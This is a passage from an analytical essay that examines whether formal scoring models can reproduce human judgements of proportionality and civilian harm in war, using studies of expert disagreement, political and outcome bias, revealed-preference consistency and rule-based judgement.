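Disagreement is also a problem for the models. It directly affects a model calibrated on people's answers, which may produce a middle position that hardly anyone on the panel holds. A model built from law mostly avoids the problem when applying the principle of distinction, but it still needs a limit on civilian harm, and its builders would naturally ask experts for one. Only the argument from dignity is largely unaffected, because it requires a person to decide even if another person would have decided differently.

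It is hard to see how experts could set a standard without agreeing, though agreement wouldn't prove them right, since they could all be making the same mistake. The law doesn't require complete agreement. The ICTY committee refers to the "reasonable military commander", and reasonable commanders may differ in close cases, so the important question is how many cases are close. The experts in the REV study matched each other only 37 per cent of the time, but they were choosing between pairs of options and never had to say how many deaths were too many.

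### How many deaths are too many

In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) presented two wartime scenarios to 289 academics from 11 countries who specialise in the law or ethics of war, 234 US and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens. The researchers asked how many civilians an attack on a legitimate military target could acceptably kill as a side effect. They then assessed the reliability of the experts' answers by testing whether the answers converged, responded to relevant facts, and resisted bias.

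Both the academics and the officers failed the first test, because neither group came reasonably close to agreeing on the numbers. Some of the disagreement followed nationality. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* describes large differences between Americans and non-Americans, among both academics and officers, and reports that Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did. A larger panel would give a more precise average of the two national standards but would not remove the difference between them.

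The academics and officers did well on the second test, but the lay people did not. The experts understood the principle in the abstract and changed their answers when the relevant facts changed.

The invented figures below show how people can understand a rule, apply it sensibly and still disagree about the result.

| Officer | Most civilian deaths accepted for a weapons store | Most accepted for a headquarters |
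|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 20 |
| C | 25 | 100 |

All three officers think the headquarters justifies four times as many civilian deaths as the weapons store, but they don't agree on how many deaths either target justifies. If a strike on the headquarters would kill ten civilians, A would refuse it and the other two would approve it.

Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, told the Israel Democracy Institute that "nobody can actually say what this number should be", referring to the coefficient that would convert military value into permitted civilian deaths. In a weighted sum, this coefficient is the exchange rate a/b. The team had hoped that experts would supply it.

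A model calibrated on officers like these could learn to rank targets but would have no good basis for a cut-off. B's limit is no more likely to be correct just because it falls in the middle. Using the strictest limit on the panel would follow the Red Cross commentary's advice to favour civilians in doubtful cases, but adding people to the panel could then only lower the limit, and one pacifist would reduce it to zero. Reporting that one officer in three would refuse the strike would be more honest and could be useful to a commander, but it would not settle the disagreement.

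Real experts' judgements are less orderly than those of the three officers. De Wijze and colleagues found that their experts responded properly to the facts, but they may not all have responded by the same amount. Some of the spread may also come from people who would give a different number if asked again, which is a separate problem.

In an exchange on Just Security, a website about law and national security, Blank, Corn and Jensen criticised another survey on collateral damage for using scenarios that lacked context, asking people to judge the consequences of attacks instead of their anticipated results, and surveying lay people. Dill, defending the survey, accepted that context often matters in real proportionality calculations but was interested in lay people's judgements as well as those of military experts. The objection about context also applies to De Wijze and colleagues, who used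 only two scenarios. More detail might bring experts closer together, though it would also give them more to disagree about. The objection about lay people is partly right, since the experts were more sensitive to the facts, but the experts still disagreed with one another.

De Wijze and colleagues concluded that the proportionality rule does not reliably protect civilians, even when both sides try to obey it. The failure to agree is enough to support that conclusion, however well or poorly the experts resisted bias.

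### Judging the commander's care

Three of the same researchers, de Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, later went further in *In Bello Proportionality* (2022), arguing that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on the experts' ability to give practical guidance. They propose understanding proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from the character of a good person instead of from rules or consequences. For a strike, the main question would presumably be whether the commander showed the care for civilians that a decent and competent officer would.

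Since experts can't agree on the number, Amichai Cohen, who directs a programme on national security at the Israel Democracy Institute, suggests focusing on what the military did before deciding to attack and how it investigated harm to civilians afterwards.

A model could still score how long the staff watched the building and whether they confirmed the target from a second source, compared weapons and considered waiting. It could also score whether anyone counted the dead after the strike and compared the total with the estimate. Most of these steps leave records, and experts would probably agree about them more readily than about an acceptable number of deaths. For the strike in Mosul, asking what anyone had done to find out who else was in the building would have been more useful than asking how many deaths were acceptable to kill two snipers.

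A score for the care a commander takes does not settle whether a strike is permissible. Suppose two commanders each watch a building for six hours, compare every weapon available and expect ten civilian deaths. One strikes and the other doesn't. If both took proper care, they get the same score. The score assesses the commander, so it is closer to a judgement of blame. The law also forbids excessive harm, however conscientious the attacker was.

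A defender of the proposal could reply that in the disputed range there is no further fact about which commander is right, so care is all anyone can require. That may be true in some cases, but it is a poor reason to stop asking which commander is right about a strike expected to kill two hundred people. Staff who know what the model checks can also fill in the records without taking much care. A score for care would therefore work better as an addition to a limit on harm than as a replacement for one.

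### Political views and targeted killing

An earlier experiment explains some of the disagreement. In *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon (2016) surveyed 331 Israeli legal experts in the summer of 2013. About half were law graduates studying for a master's degree, and the rest worked in the public and private sectors. Each expert read one version of a plan to kill two members of Islamic Jihad from the air and judged whether it was proportional.

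The researchers wrote four versions each of the plan's purpose and its circumstances (whether capture was possible and how much risk other people faced), and combined them into 16 plans. In the least favourable plan, the strike would punish two men for rocket fire that had injured two civilians. It would hit their car in Gaza City, where the risk to bystanders was considerable, and other passengers might be in the car. Each step in the table changes one thing about the purpose or the circumstances.

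| Change to the plan | Effect on the chance of a "proportional" verdict (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The strike prevents rocket fire expected within 24 hours | +20.0 |
| A similar earlier attack killed three people instead of injuring two | −1.2 |
| The targets are commanders | +7.6 |
| The plan states that capture is impossible | +13.6 |
| The car is outside the city, in an unpopulated area | +23.7 |
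| The targets are on a motorcycle, so there are no unknown passengers | +1.9 |

Only the first and fifth effects were clearly statistically significant. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues say the pattern never moves in the wrong direction, but the second row shows a small drop, well within chance. The experts barely reacted to how deadly the attacks were. The researchers suggest that participants may have seen rocket fire as random, so that an earlier death toll was little help in predicting the next attack. That would be a sensible reading of the case. But if they simply ignored the number of lives at stake, a model that counted those lives would correct that error.

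The legal experts' politics mattered more than most of these facts. Participants placed themselves on a five-point scale from extreme right to extreme left, which in Israel mainly reflects hawkish or dovish views on the conflict with the Arabs. Excluding the few at the extremes, the chance of a "proportional" verdict was 90.9 per cent for hawks, 78.1 per cent for the centre and 52.1 per cent for doves. Moving the strike from a car in a crowded city to a motorcycle in an empty area, which reduced the risk to bystanders and passengers, raised the chance by about 26 points, less than the 39-point gap between hawks and doves.

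Hawks and doves still reacted to the facts in much the same way. Both were more willing to approve the strike when it was preventive or when fewer bystanders were at risk, although their baseline levels of approval differed. The researchers also found no sign that the effect of the strike's purpose depended on the circumstances, which fits a model that adds the effects of purpose and circumstances. But only about 20 people read each plan, so the researchers could easily have missed moderate departures from either pattern.

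A model with no political inputs would still reflect the politics of the panel used to calibrate it. Based on the percentages above, a panel of three-quarters hawks and one-quarter doves would call 81 per cent of these plans proportional. With the proportions reversed, the figure would be 62 per cent. A model calibrated on either panel would treat every strike consistently, but whoever recruited the panel would have influenced the model's cut-off.

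Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues call these preferences legally irrelevant, and a model that gave the same verdict for hawks and doves would correct a real inconsistency. But it might also leave out a disagreement about military advantage, which is legally relevant. A dove may think that killing two militants rarely stops rocket fire, while a hawk may think that it usually does. Researchers could separate political preferences from such beliefs by asking each expert how many attacks the strike would prevent, then checking how much hawks' and doves' verdicts still differ among experts who give the same estimate. The study measured political views but didn't assign them, so its results can't show whether those views caused the verdicts or came with other beliefs that did.

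In 2006 the Israeli Supreme Court required targeted killings to pass several tests, including that no less harmful means would work and that the benefit justifies the harm. The experts answered a yes-or-no question about each of four stages. About 76 per cent of an average group would approve the plan on the last question alone, but only about half would answer yes to all four. (The paper prints 45.2 per cent, but its stated drop of 24 points gives 52.) The longer procedure made approval less likely, but it didn't make the experts more responsive to the facts or reduce the influence of their politics, which if anything predicted their answers slightly better than before. A filter that used one person's answers to the four questions would therefore be stricter, but its results would still depend on who answered.

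### Knowing how the strike turned out

In September 2009, Taliban fighters stole two fuel trucks, which became stuck on a river bank near Kunduz in Afghanistan. Local people came to collect the fuel. German officers called in an American jet, which bombed the trucks and killed up to 142 people, most of them civilians. A German federal prosecutor cleared the officers, finding that they had not known civilians were there.

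As with Mosul, an investigator has to judge the decision on the information available when it was made. Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law*, tested whether people can do this. They wrote three scenarios, one inspired by Kunduz (described in Furze, 2019, *How do you judge tough military decisions?*). They gave all participants the same facts about each decision, then told some that no civilians had died and others that civilians had. Anyone following the law should give the same verdict either way.

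Australian officers, students in Melbourne, and Israeli students with and without field combat experience all let the outcome bias their judgement to some degree, tending to call the attack unlawful if civilians had died and lawful if they had not. The Israeli students who had been in combat were the least affected, and the Australian officers also did fairly well. Broude and Levy suggest that people who have made operational decisions may resist the bias better than legal experts do.

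A model that ignored the outcome when judging a single decision would correct human judgement. This is one of the clearest advantages of a formula, because if a commander expects two deaths, the formula gives the same score whether the strike kills nobody or a hundred people. The advantage disappears if the builders calibrate the model on verdicts people gave after learning the result. The Metric of Evil is open to this criticism, because many of its experts presumably knew how the Bay of Pigs invasion had ended.

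The outcome is still evidence about whether the estimate was reasonable. If a unit expects two deaths per strike and repeatedly causes twenty, its next estimate of two deserves little trust, but a model that never used results would keep accepting it. A model should use past results to correct its forecasts, without judging any strike by that strike's own result.

Levy warns against simply handing investigations to experienced officers, who may be overconfident. Levy also points to research suggesting that people become more cautious when they expect others to judge them in hindsight. Such caution could protect civilians but also make a commander afraid to order a lawful attack.

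### The unidentified bystander

Uncertainty before a strike is often about who the people near the target are. *Above the Law* (2023), an article on drones and the law of armed conflict, opens with the US drone strike that killed ten people near Kabul airport on 29 August 2021. It discusses cognitive biases as one of the difficulties in such operations.

Danielson, Conway and Vonasch (2024), in *What I don't know can hurt you*, examined one such bias in five studies with 2,204 participants. In the first, 464 Americans read about a US pilot in Iraq who can fire a missile at a farmhouse. Inside are an ISIS member known for making chemical weapons and a second person, whose identity varied between versions. The share who said the pilot should fire was 77.9 per cent when the second person was another ISIS soldier, 58.5 per cent when nobody knew anything about the person, and 24.2 per cent when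 the person was an innocent farmer.

Participants also thought the unidentified person deserved to die more than the known civilians did, including a farmer who profited from the war. In a follow-up with 93 Americans, 61 per cent guessed that the unidentified person belonged to ISIS, and the average estimate of the likelihood was 57.6 out of 100. The average was 71 among those who would fire and 46 among those who would not. The researchers can't tell whether people approved the strike because they assumed guilt or assumed guilt to justify their approval.

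Danielson and colleagues describe the tendency as a potentially deadly bias, but the doubling is not in itself evidence of bias. An unidentified person might be an enemy, and people who think so have a reason to be more willing to fire. Suppose participants were as willing to fire as the known cases imply, in proportion to the chance that the person was an ISIS soldier. With a chance of 57.6 per cent, the expected share in favour would be

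0.576 × 77.9 + 0.424 × 24.2 ≈ 55 per cent,

which is close to the 58.5 per cent the researchers found. Even an even chance would give 51 per cent. Only 65 people read the version with the unidentified person, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

Any bias would therefore be in people's guesses about who the person is. The researchers treat an even chance as the neutral answer when people have no information, which is questionable. Someone inside a farmhouse with a maker of chemical weapons may well be more likely than not to be an associate, but could also be the farmer who lives there, and the scenario doesn't give enough information to tell.

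The law presumes that an unidentified person is a civilian. A model that followed this rule would count the unidentified bystander as one civilian death, just like the innocent farmer, and would correct participants who treated ignorance as grounds for suspicion. But it should not count the bystander as an ordinary civilian if there is evidence against that, such as a week of drone footage showing the person carrying chemicals into the house.

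Correcting the guess might not change the verdict. One civilian death could well be proportionate to stopping someone who makes chemical weapons, so a model of the law might permit the strike in every version. About three-quarters of the participants would then disagree with the model when the bystander was the innocent farmer. They would be applying a stricter standard than the law, or judging what the pilot should do when the model covers what the pilot may do. Neither would be a bias about identity.

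The other studies tested how far the finding extends:

- When the researchers gave exact odds, willingness to fire rose with the chance that the bystander belonged to ISIS. At even odds, 40 per cent of participants would fire, and about 30 per cent would do so even when the person was certainly a civilian. Each set of odds had only about 27 readers, so these figures are rough.
- A war between two invented countries produced similar ratings of how acceptable the bombing was, which suggests that loyalty to the American side was not the main cause.
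- In Britain, only 32.5 per cent would fire at the house with the unidentified person, and this was not significantly more than for the innocent farmer. British participants on average put the likelihood that the person belonged to ISIS at 52, which was not significantly different from even odds.

Danielson and colleagues link the national difference to belief in "total war", the view that war between nations makes no distinction between soldiers and civilians. They measured this belief with ten statements, such as "In war, everything and anything is fair game". Americans agreed with these more than Britons did, and in both countries people who agreed more were more willing to bomb. The comparison is imperfect because the first American study recruited through a different website and took place more than five years earlier.

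These attitudes create a problem for anyone who calibrates a model on the general public. People who reject the difference between soldiers and civilians disagree with the rule of distinction rather than misapply it, and their answers would push the model's weights towards permitting more civilian deaths. Excluding these people would give a standard closer to the law, but the researcher would then be choosing participants for their conclusions. It would be cleaner to take the rule of distinction from the law and use people's answers only for questions the law leaves open.

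Trained officers might do better or worse than these volunteers. The researchers found some evidence that people with ties to the military were more willing to fire on the unidentified bystander, which is a reason to test officers before assuming that training removes the problem.

### Expecting to answer for a decision

An officer may have to explain a shooting in a debriefing or an investigation, but survey participants usually answer anonymously. Schori-Eyal, Sobol-Sarag and colleagues (2022), in *Shamed If You Do, Shamed If You Do Not*, tested whether expecting to explain a decision makes people more careful. The setting was the wave of stabbings and other attacks by Palestinians in Israel that began in 2015. Participants read eight descriptions of possible attacks, most of them ambiguous, and decided whether to shoot the suspect with intent to kill.

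In the first study, the researchers told some of the 73 students that an interviewer would ask them to explain their answers, and promised the others anonymity. Those expecting the interview chose to shoot less often. The effect came from students who had earlier said they would feel little shame if their own side accidentally killed civilians. Students who had said they would feel a lot of shame answered much the same in both conditions, perhaps because they already imagined having to justify themselves.

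The second study recruited 157 Israeli soldiers and officers, most of whom the researchers approached on trains to their bases. Half wrote about their own past military debriefings, and the other half wrote about physical exercise. Writing about debriefings had no overall effect on the main measure of caution. Soldiers who expected little shame were somewhat more cautious after it, but the result fell just short of statistical significance. Schori-Eyal and colleagues point out that the samples were small and that remembering an old debriefing is weaker than expecting a new one. Soldiers had also been hearing conflicting messages, with politicians calling on them to kill attackers while the chief of the general staff told them to keep to the rules of engagement.

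The study measured caution, which is not always the same as accuracy. The researchers counted a decision to shoot as an error in seven of the eight cases, so a soldier who never fired would have looked very careful. In a real attack, that soldier might let someone die. The scenarios also involve an immediate threat on the street, unlike a planned air strike, where there is time for legal advice.

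A formula gives the same verdict whether or not anyone will question it. In that respect it corrects human judgement, because an upcoming debriefing does not change how dangerous a suspect is. But if accountability makes people look harder at the evidence, a formula would lose that benefit. A soldier who expects questions may notice that the suspect's hands are empty, and the formula can use that fact only if someone enters it.

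The study also has implications for how researchers should collect answers for a model. If expecting to give reasons changes the verdict, an anonymous online survey measures a different judgement from the one a commander makes on duty. Researchers could ask half a panel of officers to defend their verdicts to a military lawyer and let the other half answer anonymously, then compare the average verdict and the spread. If the officers who had to give reasons agreed more closely, part of the disagreement would come from how researchers ask the question.

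## Whether human judgements have the structure a model assumes

Officers who disagree about how many deaths are too many may each be following their own formula. In the invented example of the weapons store and the headquarters, all three officers accepted four times as many deaths for the headquarters as for the weapons store, so one formula with a different weight for each officer would reproduce every answer. Anyone who calibrates a model needs to know whether real people are this consistent, because no set of weights can reproduce all of one person's answers if they contradict each other.

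Testing whether a person's judgements have the structure a model assumes requires many answers from that person. The REV survey asked six questions, one for each pair of principles. Someone who put civilians above necessity, necessity above proportionality and proportionality above civilians would have contradicted themselves. But there are 64 ways to answer six either-or questions, and 24 of them fit some ranking of the four principles, so someone answering at random would look consistent three times in eight.

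### Soldiers' lives against civilians' lives

*A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) asked each participant to make 42 decisions about how to end an imaginary war. Country A is certain to defeat country B, whose rulers started the war. If A fights only B's army, millions of soldiers will die, about half from each side, but almost no civilians. If A bombs B's cities, B will surrender sooner, so the more civilians A kills, the fewer soldiers die. A can also combine the two.

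In one scenario, fighting without bombing kills six million soldiers, and killing four million civilians saves all the soldiers. Three options fall in between, such as two million civilians and three million soldiers dead. Participants chose the combination that felt morally right to them, which the instructions distinguished from what they thought was right. They judged which option was best and did not have to say whether any was permissible.

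The 21 scenarios varied the number of soldiers at risk from two to 7,000,000, and the number saved per civilian killed from 1.17 to 7. Six scenarios offered only the two extremes. The 1,745 participants, US adults recruited online in 2016, answered every scenario twice. In the baseline version, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were unwilling conscripts. In the other version, either the civilians had supported the war (for 845 participants) or the soldiers had volunteered (for 900).

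Seventy-one per cent of participants chose a middle option at least once. In each version, 85 per cent of those who chose one did so three or more times, which is too often to be accidental. Participants also saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more soldiers.

The middle answers are a problem for the weighted sum. Suppose a formula counts one civilian as two soldiers. If each civilian death saves three soldiers, every death raises the score, so the score is highest when all the civilians are killed. If each death saves only one and a half soldiers, every death lowers the score, so it is highest when none are killed. Guzmán and colleagues prove that a weighted sum always jumps between these extremes. The researchers rounded the options to the nearest million, but the rounding never makes a middle option better than the exact trade. A fixed exchange rate between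 lives therefore can't describe most of these participants.

A curved formula does better. Guzmán and colleagues fitted one to the average answer in each scenario:

v = α^(1/σ) · c^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) · s^((σ−1)/σ)

where c is the number of civilians spared, s is the number of soldiers saved, α is the weight on civilians, and σ sets how strongly the answer responds to the exchange rate. The best value of σ was close to 2, which reduces the formula to √(αc) + √((1−α)s). Because of the square roots, each extra life of one kind adds less to the score than the one before, so the best option usually saves some of each.

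The last column of this table shows the formula's recommendation, calculated from the fitted values, for the scenario with six million soldiers and four million civilians at risk.

| Version | Weight on civilians (α) | Civilians killed under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians supported the war | 0.49 | 2.4 million |
| Baseline | 0.61 | 2.0 million |
| Soldiers volunteered | 0.80 | 1.1 million |

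The weight participants give to civilian deaths depends heavily on whether the civilians supported the war, and 78 per cent of participants changed at least some answers between their two versions. Reed and colleagues had acknowledged that a principle's importance may depend on the situation. A military model with one fixed weight for civilian deaths would not reflect this difference. In this case it probably shouldn't, because civilians who support a war are still civilians in law, and it would be a mistake to copy a lower weight for them.

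Officers judging air strikes may not behave like this sample. *Robots in the moral loop*, a study with cadets, adapts the same dilemma, but the scenarios here present death tolls in the millions as certain and state exactly what is traded for each life. *The Influence of Spatial Distance and Trade-Off Salience on Ethical Decision-Making*, an eye-tracking study, objects that real life offers no such explicit rate of exchange. A commander has only estimates, usually of far fewer deaths.

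Researchers could test directly whether officers' judgements fit the weighted sum. If an officer would accept at most five civilian deaths to destroy a weapons store and at most twenty to destroy a headquarters, the sum implies a limit of twenty-five for a single bomb that destroys both, provided the two military advantages add up. If the officer would accept only fifteen, a different formula would be needed to describe that officer's judgements.

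### What makes a set of answers consistent

Economists vary prices and income to test whether a shopper's choices are consistent. In the war dilemma, the lives saved are the goods and the exchange rate is the price. Choices are consistent if they satisfy the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). Under GARP, if someone's choices show that outcome x is at least as good as outcome y, either directly or through a chain of other choices, none of their choices may show that y is strictly better than x.

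Two invented cases show how this works. In the first, 50 civilians and 100 soldiers are at risk, and each civilian killed saves two soldiers. In the second, 40 civilians and 160 soldiers are at risk, and each civilian killed saves four soldiers. The possible outcomes in each case lie on a straight line, called a budget line:

- Case 1: s = 100 − 2c
- Case 2: s = 160 − 4c

The lines cross where 30 civilians and 40 soldiers survive. Suppose an officer answers case 1 by sparing 10 civilians and saving 80 soldiers.

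| Pair of answers | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 10 civilians, 80 soldiers | 15 civilians, 100 soldiers |
| Inconsistent | 10 civilians, 80 soldiers | 35 civilians, 20 soldiers |

The first pair raises no difficulty because the officer couldn't have chosen the later outcome in case 1, where sparing 15 civilians would have saved only 70 soldiers.

The judgements in the second pair contradict each other. In case 1, the officer chose to spare 10 civilians and save 80 soldiers rather than spare 35 and save 30. Sparing 35 and saving 30 is better than sparing 35 and saving 20, so the officer must also prefer sparing 10 and saving 80 to sparing 35 and saving 20. In case 2, the officer chose to spare 35 and save 20 rather than spare 10 and save 120. Sparing 10 and saving 120 is better than sparing 10 and saving 80, so here the officer must have the opposite preference. No formula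 that gives a higher score for saving more lives can produce both choices.

When a person's answers contain no such contradiction, a researcher can rank the outcomes from least to most right, with ties where necessary, and number them in that order. These numbers form a utility function, which gives every outcome a score so that the person always picks the highest-scoring one available. A contradiction would make this impossible, because some outcome would need a score higher than its own. The scores show only the order, so a score of 10 does not mean that an outcome is twice as right as one that scores 5.

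The test requires the assumption that people would always save extra lives of one kind if they could do so without losing any of the other. Without an assumption like this, a person who didn't care which outcome happened could give any answers and never be inconsistent.

### How consistent people were

A participant could violate GARP up to 152 times in 21 scenarios. Guzmán and colleagues compared the participants with several kinds of simulated people. These are the results for the baseline version:

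| Who answered | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who compromised | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Simulated: consistent, with one random slip | 39% | 76% | 1 |
| Simulated: each answer drawn at random from participants' answers to that scenario | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulated: completely random | about 0% | 1% | 61 |

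In the two other versions, 77 and 78 per cent of participants had no violations. But over a fifth of the participants gave the same extreme answer in all 42 decisions, and anyone who does that passes automatically. The row for people who compromised is therefore the important one. Most of them still never contradicted themselves, and as a group they did better than simulated people who were consistent apart from one slip.

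The researchers conclude that the mind has an unconscious system for weighing moral values against each other. They argue that conscious reasoning would have had to keep track of up to 435 comparisons, and that "no inflexible rule" could produce consistent compromises. This goes too far, because an inflexible rule that requires no weighing and very little memory could produce them. Someone who always spared half the civilians, rounding up to the nearest million, would choose a middle option in all 15 scenarios that had one and would never violate GARP. Readers can check this against the published list of scenarios.

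Not everyone can have followed that rule, because the average share of soldiers saved rose with the exchange rate. Under the fitted formula, it rises from 43 per cent at the lowest rate to 81 per cent at the highest. But some of the consistent compromisers may have used such a rule. This doesn't matter to a modeller who only wants to reproduce their answers, since the same formula would work either way. It matters more for predicting new cases, where someone who weighs lives could answer differently from someone who splits the difference.

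### Greene's objection

The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene holds that two processes produce moral judgements in dilemmas like these. One is an emotional prohibition on harming an innocent person, and the other is a calculation that counts lives. In 2012 Greene and Fiery Cushman suggested that the prohibition is non-negotiable, which would explain why some dilemmas feel impossible to resolve. They called the idea speculative and asked for a test. Guzmán and colleagues took it to imply that people would always choose an extreme, and argued that the many middle answers refuted it.

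Greene (2023) objects in the title of his response letter that the two-process theory "does not deny that people can make compromise judgments". In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) accept that his theory allows people to respond to a changing exchange rate. They also consider a version of the theory that permits compromises, based on a 2014 paper Greene co-wrote about integrating emotion with calculation. They find this version too vague to predict which compromise someone would choose, and they deny that any version can explain why the compromises were consistent. They say Greene neither mentions nor disputes this last point.

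Both sides now accept that people can compromise, the point that matters most for a formal model. Cosmides and colleagues are right that a theory of moral judgement should explain the consistency of people's judgements. But Greene's side can reply that people could arrive at the rule of sparing half the civilians by ordinary reasoning. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow*, Greene (2023) also concedes that these dilemmas don't set a fast process against a slow one, and writes that the theory "gets much right, but needs revision". Greene still cites studies of people with brain injuries as strong evidence that separate emotional and rational responses conflict.

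If an emotional alarm sometimes overrides the weighing, a military model fitted to judgements about written cases may fail to predict the judgements of a soldier who can see the civilians.

### Rules with exceptions

Someone can also judge consistently without giving every consideration a weight, by starting from a rule and asking whether the case is an exception. The law of war often works like this. For example, a school is protected from attack but can lose that protection when soldiers fire from it.

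The most detailed model of such judgements concerns the everyday rule against jumping queues. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) analysed answers from 301 people about queues at a delicatessen, a bathroom and an airport. There were 25 scenarios in all, and each participant saw those for one setting. In one scenario, a diner who has dropped a spoon wants another; in a second, a traveller's flight leaves in 20 minutes. Participants answered yes or no to whether jumping the queue was acceptable. They also rated how much better or worse off it would leave the queue-jumper and the people waiting, and what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same.

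The share who said yes varied gradually from one scenario to the next, which fitted neither of two possible rules. "Never jump the queue" would have produced uniformly low figures, and "only if you don't want what the others are queuing for" would have produced two clear groups. The verdict was most closely related to the rating about everyone doing the same. The effects on other people had a detectable influence, but the benefit to the queue-jumper did not.

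The researchers' model has three layers. The facts of the case, such as the place and the reason, affect estimates of who gains and who loses, and those estimates affect the verdict. Some facts, such as being at an airport, also affect the verdict directly, which represents people applying a rule without further thought.

The 2022 paper builds this network from statistical tests and doesn't use it to predict anyone's answers. In a short summary of the 2024 journal version, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) report that the model predicted people's judgements better than standard machine-learning methods. A computational model can therefore predict graded permissibility, at least when the stakes are as low as a longer wait for food. But each person answered only yes or no to each case, so the gradations are in the share of people who said yes, and the study doesn't show that any individual's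 judgements were graded.

Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, propose that people sometimes ask "What if everyone did that?" alongside questions about welfare and harm. They test this in a virtual world where characters queue for water. The question would also be useful in a military model. Suppose a commander suspects that an ambulance is carrying fighters. A calculation for that one strike might favour attacking it, but if every commander attacked ambulances on similar suspicions, the wounded would lose their protection. A model that scores strikes one at a time omits this wider effect.

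### Judgements predicted by regression

Statistical regression finds the weights that make a set of ratings best predict an answer. Blais and Thompson (2008), in *Decision processes in military moral dilemmas*, applied it to military cases for Canada's defence research agency. Their 64 participants came from an online survey at Columbia University in New York. In one dilemma, a commander can reprimand a disobedient officer privately or send the officer to a court martial. In the other, a commander can let refugees into a military camp or turn them away. Both dilemmas come from the experience of senior Canadian commanders, but neither is about whether to use lethal force.

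Participants rated each option's moral intensity, which here covers how likely and how serious its effects would be and how much society would approve. Differences in these ratings predicted which option participants judged more moral. Those judgements predicted participants' choices more consistently than the intensity ratings did.

This is fairly weak support for a weighted sum. The same people supplied both the ratings and the judgements, and someone who thinks an option is wrong will probably also say that society disapproves of it. With only two dilemmas, the regression compares people with one another, so it can't show that a person applies the same weights from case to case. It also didn't predict answers to new dilemmas.

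The weights may not apply to soldiers either. *Toward a framework of moral challenges in military operations* describes an experiment with the same two dilemmas in which civilians split about evenly over whether to admit the refugees, while about 80 per cent of military participants refused them entry. They tended to justify refusal by its long-term effects on the deployment. A regression on civilians' answers would not have shown how much that consideration matters to people who have to run a camp.

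### Consistency without correctness

Every option in the war dilemma that includes bombing is illegal because, as Guzmán and colleagues note, the law prohibits deliberate attacks on civilians, no matter how many soldiers the attacks would save. All the participants who compromised therefore chose a war crime at least once, and most of them made perfectly consistent choices. An officer who always accepted twice as many civilian deaths as the law allows would also pass the test for consistency.

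Consistency is still worth having, because an officer whose answers contradict each other must be wrong somewhere. Checking the answers against a model could reveal the contradiction and prompt the officer to reconsider. But a formula that reproduces a consistent officer's answers also reproduces that officer's mistakes and will repeat them in new cases.

### From one person to a group

The curved formula accounts for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the average answers, but an average can look consistent even if it doesn't describe any individual's answers. Suppose half of a panel always spares every civilian and the other half always saves every soldier. On average, the panel spares half the civilians and saves half the soldiers, so a researcher who saw only the averages would fit a formula for compromise even though nobody on the panel compromised.

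Voting doesn't solve the problem. Suppose three officers rank an air strike, a ground raid and waiting:

| Officer | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Air strike | Ground raid | Waiting |
| B | Ground raid | Waiting | Air strike |
| C | Waiting | Air strike | Ground raid |

Each of the three officers ranks the options consistently, but two prefer the air strike to the raid, two prefer the raid to waiting, and two prefer waiting to the air strike. These majority preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them. A committee can therefore have inconsistent preferences even when its members are consistent, though not every committee does. Anyone building one formula for a panel has to choose how to combine the members' views as well as a set of weights.

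### Absolute prohibitions

A weighted sum allows trade-offs between all its terms. In the score S = aM − bC, a large enough military advantage M outweighs any number of civilian deaths C. Raising b increases the advantage needed to outweigh each death, but that amount is always finite.

Some participants may have been unwilling to sacrifice civilians to save any number of soldiers. Guzmán and colleagues say that no well-behaved formula can represent such a view, and write it as a rule: choose the option that spares the most civilians, and use soldiers' lives only to break ties. A weighted sum can imitate this rule over a limited set of cases. Bombing saved at most seven soldiers per civilian killed in the experiment, so a formula that counts one civilian as eight soldiers would spare every civilian in all 21 scenarios. The same formula would favour bombing if each civilian death saved nine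 soldiers. The experiment therefore can't distinguish someone who would never bomb civilians from someone who would do so only to save more than seven soldiers per civilian killed.

A filter can express the prohibition directly. It removes every option that involves deliberately attacking civilians, and the model scores only the options that remain. The ethical governor's prohibitions work this way. In the war dilemma, a filter would leave only the option of fighting without bombing, which is the legally correct result even though the most people die under it.

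A filter handles uncertainty poorly. One that blocks any attack with some chance of hitting a misidentified civilian will block nearly all attacks. If it instead allows a chance of one in a thousand, someone has still had to decide how much risk is acceptable. The law avoids part of this difficulty by tolerating some unintended harm to civilians. A model that followed the law would therefore use a filter to decide what an attack may target and a score to decide how much incidental harm is excessive, and only the score would need an exchange rate.

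## How far a model's score depends on its builder's choices

A filter can take its prohibitions from the law, but someone still has to choose how the score that follows weighs one consideration against another. Supporters of formal models can accept this and still claim that a formula is more consistent than people, because it gives the same strike the same score every time. A hawk and a dove may reach opposite verdicts on that strike, and an investigator may judge it differently after hearing how it turned out.

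That comparison keeps the formula fixed and changes the person using it. A fair test of consistency should also keep the strike fixed and change the builder's choices, such as the weights, the units or the wording of a prompt. If a defensible change reverses the answer, the inconsistency has only moved from the people who judge strikes to the people who build models. There is already some reason to expect this, because many sets of weights would have reproduced the REV model's six answers, users of REBAR can edit its difficulty tables, and the noncombatant casualty value ranged from zero to 30 depending on the target.

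### Weights that nobody chooses

One way to remove the builder's influence is to let software compute the weights. Researchers partly funded by the US Department of Defense have proposed this for testing autonomous weapons in simulation, where there are too many situations for a person to judge each one. People would decide beforehand what to measure, the software would weight the measures during the simulation, and a commander would choose from a few options at the end. The researchers say a weapon could also use the method on its own to decide whether to fire. They assume that somebody has already found good ethical measures.

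The commander's choice at the end is weaker than it sounds, because the weights determine which options the commander gets to see.

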